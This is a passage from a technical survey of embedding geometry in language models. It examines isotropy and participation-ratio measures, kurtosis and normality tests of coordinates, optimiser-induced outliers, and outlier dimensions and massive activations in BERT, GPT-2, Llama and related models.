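where N is the number of embeddings. If the true value is 768, then 768 embeddings give about 384 and 10,000 give about 713. If the true value is 4, a few hundred embeddings are plenty. Their corrected estimator averages only over products of different embeddings, because the terms that pair an embedding with itself cause the bias. They tested it on the last tokens of up to 483 sentences per language in Llama 3, where the uncorrected ratio was much too low in small samples.

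Noise can push the ratio the other way. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) analyses token vectors averaged over a limited number of contexts. The leftover variation between contexts adds roughly the same variance in every direction, which makes the cloud look rounder than it is. This variation differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, so a comparison of uncorrected ratios could have ranked the runs by their noise. To correct for this, the paper splits the contexts into two halves and computes the ratio from the covariance between them, since independent noise in the two halves averages out.

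TwoNN's error is harder to correct because a point's nearest neighbours are not close to it in high dimensions. In a 768-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the nearest of 10,000 points is typically about 36 away, compared with an average distance of 39. A rough calculation puts the TwoNN estimate near 150 for both artificial clouds, far below the correct 768. Intrinsic dimension estimates for language models are therefore more useful for comparing layers or checkpoints at a fixed sample size than as absolute numbers.

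### Why GPT-2 scored 10⁻¹⁷⁴

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, computed I(W) on sentences from a similarity benchmark and got 5.05 × 10⁻⁵ for BERT and 5.02 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ for GPT-2. They describe both models as extremely anisotropic, but the difference of 169 orders of magnitude is mostly due to the lengths of the embedding vectors.

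The natural logarithms of the two scores are −9.9 and −399. A vector's projection onto a unit vector u can't be larger than the vector's length, so if the longest embedding has length L, every term in F(u) lies between e⁻ᴸ and eᴸ, and I(W) can't be smaller than e⁻²ᴸ. GPT-2's score therefore requires at least one embedding longer than 199. This fits Rudman and colleagues' measurements on Wikipedia text, in which single coordinates of GPT-2's mean vector reached 198. BERT's layer normalisation keeps its embeddings much shorter. With no embedding longer than 30, BERT could not score below about 10⁻²⁶ even if all its embeddings lay on a single line.

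Rescaling the artificial clouds has the same effect. Multiplying every vector of the offset cloud by 10 lowers its score from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹²⁰ without changing any angle. Dividing each cloud by its root-mean-square length gives scores of 0.49 for the offset cloud and 0.78 for the stretched one. The score also depends on sampling, because the longest projections dominate the sum. With 10,000 vectors, the stretched cloud would score around 10⁻²⁸ instead of its limiting value of 10⁻⁸⁴.

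Rajaee and Pilehvar's results contain further signs of this. When they subtracted the mean of the embeddings, BERT's score rose to 0.010, so a shared mean accounted for much of its low value. GPT-2's score fell to 2.49 × 10⁻²²⁰, which means that its embeddings also vary enormously around their mean. For a separate collection of verbs, they report nearly equal scores of 2.26 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-2 and 2.24 × 10⁻⁵ for BERT.

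Their main finding was that the embeddings look more isotropic within clusters. After they sorted the embeddings into 20 clusters and centred each cluster, BERT scored 0.262 and GPT-2 scored 4.06 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Part of this increase again comes from length, because an embedding usually lies closer to its cluster's mean than to the origin, so centring shortens it. Measuring how much of the increase reflects shape would require a score that ignores scale.

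### Across layers

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, avoided the problem of scale by using the top principal component's share of the variance after centring. They passed Wikipedia text through encoders, which attend to tokens on both sides, and decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens. In the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, the share was fairly even across layers. In the decoders, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama-2 and Falcon, the share was low in the early and late layers and high in the middle ones.

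In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of Razzhigaev and colleagues' result. The participation ratio rose towards the middle layers and then fell, whereas a large top component would have lowered it in those layers. The choice of tokens could explain the difference. Razzhigaev and colleagues used running text, where massive activations at the first token of a passage can alone create a dominant direction, while Chun and colleagues used only the last token of each sentence.

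The Patnaik-Pearson dimension is another measure of the layers. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, starts from a Gaussian cloud with a different width in each direction, where the squared distance between two points is a weighted sum of squared Gaussian variables. Patnaik's approximation replaces this sum with a chi-squared variable whose degrees of freedom are (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², for weights aᵢ. Here the weights are the variances, so the formula gives the participation ratio. Hadfield's definition, however, uses the singular values of the centred data as the weights, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. The result is always at least as large as the participation ratio and often much larger. For the stretched cloud, it is 412 instead of 4.

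The 994 unused entries in BERT's input table, placeholders that stand for no word, are a real example of an offset cloud. Hadfield reports that their vectors have an average length of 1.161, that their mean has length 1.154, and that subtracting the mean reduces the average length to 0.125. These numbers are consistent, since 1.154² + 0.125² is very nearly 1.161². The mean accounts for almost 99 per cent of the squared length, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.99. Yet the Patnaik-Pearson dimension is 561, close to the roughly 610 that 994 vectors drawn from N(0, I) would give. The vectors therefore form an extremely narrow cone but have nearly equal variance in all directions.

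To follow the dimension through the network, Hadfield drew random tokens from the vocabulary and passed them through the layers:

| Model | Tokens per sample | At the input | In later layers | Same number of vectors from N(0, I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 512 | about 380 | steady fall to about 120 at the end | about 420 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2,000 | about 1,200 | about 200 until layer 20, then up to about 500 | about 1,220 |

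The last column, which follows from standard random matrix theory, shows that the input vectors are close to isotropic by this measure and that the layers create most of the inequality. For DeepSeek, Hadfield also reports a dimension of roughly half the maximum of 1,536 for samples of 1,536 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with 1,200 for 2,000 tokens. A more general limitation is that random tokens may produce a different cloud of vectors from a real sentence, because each vector depends on its context.

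### During training

Razzhigaev and colleagues also measured training checkpoints from several decoders. In Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B, the top component's share grew during training and then levelled off. The intrinsic dimension, averaged over layers, rose sharply at first and later declined in models from the Bloom, Pythia and TinyLlama families. So for part of training, variance was concentrating in one direction while the local dimension was increasing. Both can happen at once because a cloud of embeddings can grow longer while becoming more intricate at small scales.

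Li and colleagues tracked the eigenvalue-based effective rank in OLMo-2 and Pythia models, using the last layer's vector for the final token of each of 15,000 web texts. The rank collapsed early in training, while the learning rate was still rising, then expanded two- to threefold, and finally contracted as variance concentrated in the leading directions. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout. During the expansion, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came during the later contraction.

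The rank kept changing after pretraining. In Tülu 3.1, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, it rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that a lower rank goes with a narrower range of solutions, though they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

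They also tested whether the directions with the most variance matter most to the model's answers. On SciQ, a set of science questions with four options each, Pythia-1B answered 83.8 per cent correctly. With only the top 10 directions of its last-layer vectors, accuracy dropped to 22.5 per cent, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With those 10 directions removed and all the others kept, it was 84.9 per cent. OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0 per cent with all directions, 15.5 per cent with only the top 10, and 96.6 per cent without them. The directions that dominate the participation ratio and the top component's share were therefore almost irrelevant to this task, and the information the models needed lay in directions that barely affect these scores.

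## Skewness and tail weight of single coordinates

The mean and covariance of a cloud don't determine the shape of each coordinate's distribution. The coin-flip square has the same mean and covariance as N(0, I), and a cloud whose coordinates are almost always near zero and occasionally enormous can too. Skewness and kurtosis measure these differences. Both use the standardised coordinate z, which is the coordinate x minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. Skewness is the average of z³, which is positive when the longer tail lies on the right. Kurtosis is the average of z⁴, so a value 10 standard deviations from the mean contributes 10,000 times as much as a value one standard deviation away.

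| Distribution | Skewness | Kurtosis | Share beyond 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 3 | 0.006% |
| Laplace (exponential decay on both sides) | 0 | 6 | 0.35% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 0 | 9 | 0.36% |
| Exponential | 2 | 9 | 0.67% |

Kurtosis is never below 1. Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis, so that the Gaussian value becomes 0.

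Much of the recent interest in kurtosis comes from quantisation, which stores each of a model's numbers in a few bits. As *KurTail* (2025) explains, k-bit quantisation divides the range between the smallest and largest value into 2ᵏ equal intervals. With 4 bits and values between −3.2 and 3.2, each interval is 0.4 wide. If the range is symmetric and must include a single value of 27.7, each interval is about 3.5 wide, and nearly all ordinary values fall into one or two of them.

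### Why large samples always fail

A Q-Q plot compares a whole distribution with the Gaussian by plotting each of the n sorted values against the value a Gaussian sample of the same size would typically have at that rank. Gaussian data give a straight line, skewed data give a curve, and heavy tails bend the ends away from a straight line.

The Shapiro-Wilk test summarizes this plot with a number, W, which is close to the squared correlation between the plot's two sets of values. A W well below 1 is evidence against normality. The Anderson-Darling test measures the gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a fitted Gaussian, with extra weight on gaps in the tails. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a departure at least as large as the one observed if the data were Gaussian.

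The p-value depends on the sample size as much as on the shape of the distribution. Suppose a coordinate has a kurtosis of 3.1 instead of the Gaussian value of 3, a difference that would matter in hardly any application. In n independent Gaussian values, the measured kurtosis varies by chance with a standard deviation of about √(24/n). For n = 300 that is 0.28, so a difference of 0.1 is well within the noise. For n = 224,970 it is 0.010, and the same difference is almost 10 standard deviations. No real coordinate is exactly Gaussian, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejection. For large samples, the size of the skewness and kurtosis is therefore more informative than the p-value. Both tests also assume independent values, but the values for tokens from the same sentence are not independent.

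### The numbers inside one vector

The embeddings can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. Some studies test whether the 768 numbers in a row look like a Gaussian sample, while others test the numbers in a column, and the two tests can give opposite results.

In the cloud where one coordinate has a mean of 27.7, the others have a mean of 0, and every coordinate is Gaussian with variance 1, each column is exactly Gaussian. Each row, however, has a kurtosis of about 190 because it contains one very large value. The opposite happens when a single vector g is drawn from N(0, I) and each token's embedding is set to g or −g by a coin flip. Every row is then a Gaussian sample, but each column contains only two values and has a kurtosis of 1.

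Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, tested the distribution of coordinates within static word vectors, treating each 300-dimensional vector as 300 observations of one random variable. The coordinates of a typical word vector average almost exactly zero, so the cosine between two vectors nearly equals the Pearson correlation between their coordinates. Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, so the distribution of coordinates within a vector affects how well cosine works as a similarity measure.

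In Shapiro-Wilk tests on the words from nine similarity benchmarks, the pass rates were 92 to 98 per cent for word2vec, 21 to 90 per cent for fastText and 0 to 16 per cent for GloVe. At the usual 5 per cent level, 95 per cent of truly Gaussian samples would pass. The GloVe vectors were bell-shaped apart from a couple of prominent outliers. Replacing the cosine with a rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers, significantly improved GloVe's agreement with human judgements on three benchmarks, for example from 40.8 to 46.0 on SimLex-999. It did not significantly improve agreement for word2vec or fastText. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) reports instead that most fastText vectors fail the test, so the result for fastText may depend on which words or vectors are tested.

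Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, repeated the test on 59,561 last-layer vectors from BERT-base, using sentences built from templates such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly." Between 99.89 and 100 per cent of the vectors failed. When they tested a random 300 of the 768 numbers in each vector, 47 to 49 per cent failed.

A few extreme coordinates could explain both results. A random sample of 300 of the 768 numbers includes any given coordinate 39 per cent of the time. If one extreme coordinate always caused a rejection and the other 767 numbers were Gaussian, about 42 per cent of the subsamples would fail, including 3 per cent by chance. The observed rate is only slightly higher, and Lepori and McCoy's Q-Q plots show at least one large outlier and several smaller ones in each vector. A test on 300 numbers would miss mild departures in the rest, but the rejections are not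 evidence that the bulk is far from Gaussian. They are also not evidence about the shape of the columns, because a coordinate with an unusual mean can make every row fail even if its own distribution is Gaussian.

### One coordinate across many tokens

In *"Average" Approximates "First Principal Component"?*, Wang, Dong and Shang (2021) collected 224,970 BERT vectors from 4,000 sentences and computed the skewness and kurtosis of each of the 768 coordinates across all tokens. They ran no normality tests because, with a sample this large, the tests would reject normality for even a tiny departure.

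| | Gaussian value | Average over coordinates | Standard deviation between coordinates | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness | 0 | 0.006 | 0.588 | 0.005 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 3.96 | 3.38 | 0.010 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that each coordinate is approximately normal. Their averages are consistent with this, but their spreads are not. The last column gives the spread expected from the sample size if the coordinates were exactly Gaussian and the tokens were independent. The measured spreads are more than 100 and more than 300 times as large. Counting each sentence as one observation would raise the expected spreads to only 0.04 and 0.08.

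The near-zero average skewness is almost uninformative, because positive and negative values cancel. If we flip the signs of a coordinate's gain and bias in the final layer normalisation, and of the weights applied to that coordinate, BERT's predictions stay the same but the coordinate's skewness changes sign. Neither sign therefore gives better predictions, so the average would probably be near zero even if every coordinate were strongly skewed.

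Kurtosis does not cancel in this way, and its spread limits how Gaussian the coordinates can be. For any set of numbers, the variance is at most (maximum − mean) × (mean − minimum). Since kurtosis is never below 1, the average and spread imply that at least one coordinate has a kurtosis above 7.8, higher than that of a Laplace distribution. The true maximum is probably much higher. For instance, 740 coordinates with a kurtosis of 3.3 and 28 with a kurtosis of about 21 would produce nearly the same average and spread.

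Wang and colleagues also drew Q-Q plots for 11 coordinates, and all 11 lines were nearly straight. In the example with 28 strongly non-Gaussian coordinates, a random choice of 11 would include none of them about two times in three. The plots are therefore consistent with most coordinates being close to Gaussian and a minority being far from it.

Small samples produce the opposite problem. In *QAEncoder*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the Anderson-Darling test to each coordinate of whole-text embeddings of questions about a single document. The test did not reject normality for any coordinate, which they take as support for a Gaussian model. They don't state the sample size, but they describe 10 questions per document as typically sufficient for their method, and with 10 values the test would detect only very large departures from normality. Even if all 768 coordinates were exactly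 Gaussian, testing at the 5 per cent level would produce about 38 rejections on average, so with no rejections the threshold was probably stricter.

### From small covariances to independence

Wang, Dong and Shang justify treating BERT's coordinates as independent by comparing the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix with the variances on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries average 0.0101, with a standard deviation of 0.0116, while the variances average 0.1747. Each off-diagonal entry is small, but there are 589,056 of them, so their combined effect may not be.

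The participation ratio, (tr Σ)² divided by the sum of all squared entries of Σ, measures their combined effect. The numerator is (768 × 0.1747)², or about 18,000. The squared off-diagonal entries average 0.0101² + 0.0116² and sum to about 139. The squared variances add at least 23, so the participation ratio is at most 18,000/162, or about 110, compared with 768 for independent coordinates with equal variances.

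A typical pair of coordinates has a correlation of about 0.09, which is weak for any one pair but more than 40 times what would be expected by chance with this many independent tokens, so the coordinates are not independent. Even zero covariance would not have proved independence, as the example of the two crossing lines shows.

The lengths of the vectors support the same conclusion. If BERT's coordinates were independent Gaussians with the same means and variances, the squared lengths of its vectors would vary by 12 per cent around their average, but the measured variation is 25 per cent. Wang, Dong and Shang attribute the difference to kurtosis, though correlations between coordinates would also increase the variation.

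The finding they set out to explain can be explained without either assumption. For a set of BERT vectors, the mean and the first principal component point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9994. They computed the component without subtracting the mean, so a large mean will dominate it whatever the distribution of the coordinates. When they drew artificial vectors from independent Gaussians with BERT's means and variances, the cosine was 0.9995. This match confirms the role of the mean, but it isn't evidence that real coordinates are Gaussian.

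### Gaussian and Laplacian shapes in current models

Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024), in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, plotted histograms of Llama-3-8B's activations on web text at three depths in the network. The vectors entering the attention and MLP blocks looked Gaussian, while the intermediate vectors inside those blocks looked Laplacian, with a sharper peak and longer tails. Some values were extreme outliers. They judged the shapes by eye, laying the best-fitting curve over each histogram.

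A histogram of a whole vector pools all coordinates, so it differs from both a row and a column. Suppose half the coordinates have mean 1, half have mean −1, and all have variance 1. The pooled histogram is a single bell centred at zero, but the average cosine between vectors is 0.5. The zero mean that Liu and colleagues report is therefore compatible with a large shared mean vector. They suggest that layer normalisation may cause the zero mean, but Llama models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

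The pooled shape is the relevant one for their purpose, because they speed up the model by setting values near zero to exactly zero. Removing the half of the values nearest zero discards 7.1 per cent of the squared length if the values are Gaussian, but only 3.3 per cent if they are Laplacian. Removing half the values throughout Llama-3-8B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.87 to 6.67.

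Liu and colleagues leave the cause of the Laplacian shape open, but they mention that the product of a Gaussian vector and an independent Gaussian matrix follows a generalised Laplace distribution. That can't account for what they observed, because each coordinate of the product has a kurtosis of 3(1 + 2/d) in d dimensions, which is 6 for d = 2 but only 3.001 for Llama's 4,096 dimensions. Inside the MLP, a likelier source is the gating step, which multiplies pairs of values. The product of two independent Gaussian values with zero mean has a kurtosis of 9.

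*Expected Attention* (Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou, 2025) found similar shapes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The hidden states were roughly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers, and the queries looked more clearly Gaussian. In attention, the model takes the inner product of a token's query vector with the stored key vector of each earlier token, and the exponential of the result determines how much attention that earlier token receives.

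Devoto and colleagues use the Gaussian shape to predict which stored tokens future queries will need, so that the model can delete the others. If queries have mean μ and covariance Σ, then for a key k in d dimensions

average of exp(⟨q, k⟩/√d) = exp(⟨μ, k⟩/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d)).

The formula requires only that the inner product ⟨q, k⟩ be Gaussian, which is easier to satisfy than requiring every coordinate to be Gaussian. But the formula is sensitive to the tail of the inner product's distribution, because the exponential magnifies large scores. If the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of their exponentials is 1.65 for a Gaussian and 2 for a Laplace distribution. At a standard deviation of 1.4, the averages are 2.7 and 50.

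The predicted attention correlated strongly with the real attention in Llama-3.1-8B. Deleting half of the stored tokens lowered Qwen3-8B's score on Ruler, a test of long texts, only from 95.3 to 94.7, and Gemma3-12B's from 95.2 to 92.7. These scores are indirect evidence about the shape of the distribution, because the method only needs to rank the tokens correctly.

### Kurtosis, axes and the optimiser

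Kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, and Elhage and colleagues also investigated why it is so high along the model's own axes. In a typical layer of their model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text.

The architecture gives little reason to expect heavy tails in single coordinates. Layers read from and write to the hidden state through weight matrices, so rotating the hidden state and then rotating the matrices to compensate would leave the model's outputs unchanged. Elhage and colleagues looked for what breaks this symmetry. One candidate was layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each its own gain. When they replaced it with a version that works the same way however the axes are rotated, the tails became, if anything, heavier.

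Rounding errors were another possible cause of the outliers, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss. Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their hidden states was almost exactly 3. When all layers shared one rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated axes the layers computed in, but they almost vanished there too when each layer had its own rotation. The outliers therefore arise mainly when many layers work in the same axes, and the model doesn't need them to perform well.

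The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update of each weight separately and so depends on the axes. Elhage and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a thought experiment in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

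Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, compared the algorithms on GPT-2 models. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp, which also rescales each parameter separately, and about 3.0 with SGD. The SGD model also learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so weaker training could explain its low kurtosis. Their second experiment addresses this. They ran Adam in randomly rotated axes and also changed the attention formula, and the kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. Changing the formula alone left the outliers in place. This is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is the main cause of the outliers.

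As with a randomly rotated hidden state, a kurtosis near 3 is not evidence that the embeddings are Gaussian. The size of a large kurtosis also needs care. If one coordinate holds a share f of a vector's squared length and the rest look Gaussian, the kurtosis within the vector is approximately

3(1 − f)² + f²d.

The kurtosis therefore grows with the number of coordinates d even if the outlier's share stays the same. With f = 0.5, it is about 190 for 768 coordinates and about 1,000 for 4,096. Kaul and colleagues expect larger models to have higher kurtosis, but this follows only if the outlier grows along with the vector. If the outlier's size were fixed, its share would shrink as d increased, and the kurtosis would return to 3.

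### Heavy tails in a bounded vector

In the strict sense, a heavy-tailed variable exceeds t with a probability that falls only as a power of t. *IGLU* (Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto, 2026) contrasts the Gaussian, whose tail shrinks faster than exponentially, with the Cauchy distribution, whose density falls only as 1/x². A standard Cauchy variable lies more than 10 units from zero about 6 per cent of the time, while the probability for a standard Gaussian is around 10⁻²³.

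No coordinate of an embedding can have a power-law tail that continues forever, because its values are bounded. Layer normalisation gives a BERT vector a mean of zero and a length of √768, so before gain and bias no coordinate can exceed √767, or about 27.7. Unnormalised hidden states can be much larger, but they are also bounded, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many inputs.

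Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian. For a variable with mean zero, this means that some constant K satisfies

P(|x| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2K²)) for every t.

Many proofs about learning methods require only this property, so they technically apply to embeddings. However, their guarantees usually weaken as K grows, and boundedness alone gives a very large K. For a coordinate between −27.7 and 27.7, the standard choice is K = 27.7. The right-hand side then stays above 1 until t reaches 32.6, beyond the coordinate's maximum, so the bound is true but gives no information about the tails.

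A sub-Gaussian tail bound can be loose even when its constant K is computed from the exact distribution. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for 767 of every 768 tokens and ±27.7 for the remaining one. Its variance is 1 and its kurtosis is 768. The smallest valid K is about 7.2, which bounds the probability of an absolute value above 10 by 0.77, while the true probability is 0.0013.

In papers on language models, "heavy-tailed" usually describes activations with a high kurtosis or a few extreme values, neither of which implies a power law. A few tokens can be enough to produce a high kurtosis. For example, if a coordinate follows a standard Gaussian except at one token in a thousand, where a massive activation gives it a value of 100, its kurtosis across tokens is about 820. Removing those tokens brings it back to 3.

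### Activations, weights and gradients

Gradient noise, the random variation in training updates, can also be heavy-tailed, as can a model's weights. Kang and colleagues cite heavy-tailed gradient noise to support an activation function designed for heavy-tailed inputs, but the distribution of the updates does not determine the distribution of the values passing through the network.

Weights and activations can also differ in kurtosis. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models trained with Adam and with Muon, a newer optimiser. The Muon models had lower activation kurtosis on four benchmarks, but their weights showed no comparable difference. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) tests whether accumulating activation outliers explain why a model became harder to store with 4 bits late in training, but it measures the excess kurtosis of the weights. This rose from 1.2 to 27.9 and then declined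 while the 4-bit errors grew, so the paper concludes that outliers are not the cause. That is evidence against outliers in the weights, but the activation outliers could have kept growing.

In a heavy-tailed weight spectrum, a few eigenvalues of WᵀW are far larger than the rest, where W is a weight matrix. The individual weights need not be heavy-tailed. If the eigenvalues follow a power law and W is rotated randomly on both sides, the spectrum is unchanged, but the entries of W will look nearly Gaussian, with a kurtosis close to 3, as long as no single eigenvalue dominates.

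## Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Embeddings contain two kinds of extreme values. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across most tokens is far larger than that of other coordinates. Massive activations are extreme values that occur at only a few tokens, often just the first one in the text. Outlier dimensions mainly shift the mean of the embeddings and concentrate them in a narrow cone, while massive activations mainly give their distribution heavy tails.

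Two artificial clouds show how differently the usual scores respond. The first is the earlier Gaussian cloud, in which one of the 768 coordinates has a mean of 27.7. The second is a standard Gaussian cloud, except that one coordinate is 1,000 for one token in a thousand.

| Score | Outlier dimension | Massive activation |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Kurtosis of the coordinate across tokens | 3 | about 1,000 |
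| Top component's share of the variance | 0.0013 | 0.57 |

### Which coordinates make the cone

The cosine between two vectors u and v is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ/(|u||v|). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each coordinate's contribution over 500,000 random pairs from a sample of 85,000 Wikipedia tokens. They did this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which learns to predict a text's tokens in random order. All four models have 12 layers with 768 coordinates each. The table gives the two layers with the highest average cosine in each model.

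| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share of top coordinate | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT | 10 | 0.396 | 81.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| RoBERTa | 7 | 0.705 | 72.6% | 19.3% | 3.2% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |
| XLNet | 10 | 0.887 | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
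| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In word2vec and GloVe, by comparison, no coordinate contributed more than 10.5 per cent of the average cosine. When Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top five coordinates, the average cosine fell to 0.25 or less in every layer of every transformer they tested.

They conclude that the cone is an artefact of a few coordinates, not a global property of the space. That holds only in the model's own axes, where one to three coordinates account for almost all of the long mean vector. The average cosine is the same whichever axes are used.

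XLNet's last layer is a good test of the cone formula, c ≈ |m|² / (|m|² + tr Σ). One coordinate has a mean of 180, while the other 767 have a mean of about −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. This makes |m|² about 32,400 and the total variance of the other coordinates about 455, so the formula predicts an average cosine of 0.986. The measured value is 0.884.

The calculation leaves out the variance of the extreme coordinate, which Timkey and van Schijndel describe as exceptionally high. If that coordinate had a standard deviation of about 62, the formula would match the measured value. However, the formula assumes that the vectors have similar lengths, and this coordinate accounts for nearly all of the length. A more direct calculation gives the measured value if the coordinate is near zero at about 5 per cent of tokens and large at the rest.

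### One coordinate can decide which tokens look similar

A coordinate with the same large value at every token would raise all cosines by a similar amount and barely change their ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also computed the squared correlation (r²) between the cosines of the same pairs before and after deleting the top coordinate. In BERT's layer 11, r² was 0.046, and in XLNet's last layer it was 0.028, so cosines computed from the remaining 767 coordinates explained almost none of the variation in the original cosines. In GPT-2's last layer, r² was 0.819 after deleting one coordinate but 0.232 after deleting three.

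A coordinate can have this effect even with an ordinary variance, because the inner product multiplies its deviations by its mean. In the first artificial cloud, the outlier coordinate has the same variance as the others, but it adds 2 × 27.7² + 1, or about 1,536, to the variance of the inner product, twice as much as the other 767 coordinates together. Its share of the variation in cosines is smaller, because a larger value also lengthens the vector.

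Euclidean distance subtracts one vector from the other, so a mean shared by both cancels out. In BERT's last layer, the r² between cosines before and after deleting the top coordinate was only 0.213. For distances, it was 0.990 after deleting the coordinate with the highest variance.

Some of the published r² values are probably copying errors. The results for deleting three coordinates are identical to those for deleting five in every layer of all four transformers, and the distance results for RoBERTa and XLNet match the cosine results to every digit.

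### Whether the model needs these coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's predictions. They set a single coordinate in one of the last four layers to zero and measured the change in predicted probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant coordinates changed the predictions very little. One possible reason is that a coordinate can raise the scores of all candidate words by nearly the same amount, which leaves their probabilities nearly unchanged. The mismatch between a coordinate's influence on cosine similarity and its influence on predictions was smaller in BERT.

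Removing outlier dimensions from every layer, by contrast, makes BERT much worse at predicting masked words. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for dimensions in which both the gain and the bias of layer normalisation were at least three standard deviations from their averages in at least half of the layers. BERT-base had two, 308 and 381. Setting their gains and biases to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of the model's 110 million parameters but raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, removing the outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

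The two sets of results are compatible. Kovaleva and colleagues also found that zeroing the outliers in only the last layer did little harm, and that the damage grew as they zeroed them in earlier layers too. The intermediate computation therefore depends on these coordinates much more than the final step from hidden state to prediction does.

BERT can also learn to work without its outlier dimensions. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both outliers after fine-tuning BERT for a task, scores fell by up to 44 points, with the largest drop on a sentence similarity test. Removing them before fine-tuning lowered scores by between 0.7 and 2.9 points. The large drops therefore show that a trained network has come to rely on its outliers, even though the tasks don't require them.

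### Positions and frequent tokens

A model's outlier dimensions occur at the same coordinates in almost every vector. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) passed movie reviews and Quora questions through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. In BERT, coordinate 557 held the smallest value in 96.6 per cent of 3.68 million vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 always held the largest value, and coordinate 77 held the smallest in 88 per cent of vectors. Setting these coordinates to zero brought the average cosine similarity between vectors close to zero, the value expected under isotropy.

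The outlier coordinates for BERT-base differ from those reported by Kovaleva and colleagues, who note that copies of the model from different repositories have outliers in different coordinates, so the two teams may have used different versions.

Luo and colleagues traced the outliers to the vectors that encode position. The vector for BERT's first position also has its minimum at coordinate 557, and the layer normalisation gains are unusually large at that coordinate. Since all tokens share the same gains, a feature of one position can spread to every token. To test this explanation, they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors. Only the model with position vectors developed an outlier.

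That experiment is weaker evidence than it appears. Without position vectors, RoBERTa can't use word order, and its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the model with them. The outlier could be absent because the model had no positions to encode or because it had learned so little.

Token frequency is another possible source of outlier dimensions. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's outlier coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data. The correlation was strongest in the middle layers for coordinate 381 and in the early layers for coordinate 308. Tokens with large values in these coordinates also received more attention from other tokens. Removing the outliers eliminated the vertical stripes in the attention maps, which mark tokens that nearly all others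 attend to.

A coordinate that varies with frequency, punctuation or position can explain the low r² values. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the highest-variance coordinates often take distinct values at full stops and at the first token, so cosine similarities in the later layers partly reflect punctuation and position instead of meaning.

Correlation doesn't establish that frequency causes the outliers, so Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models on altered data. The table gives each model's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, before and after removal of the coordinate whose loss does the most damage.

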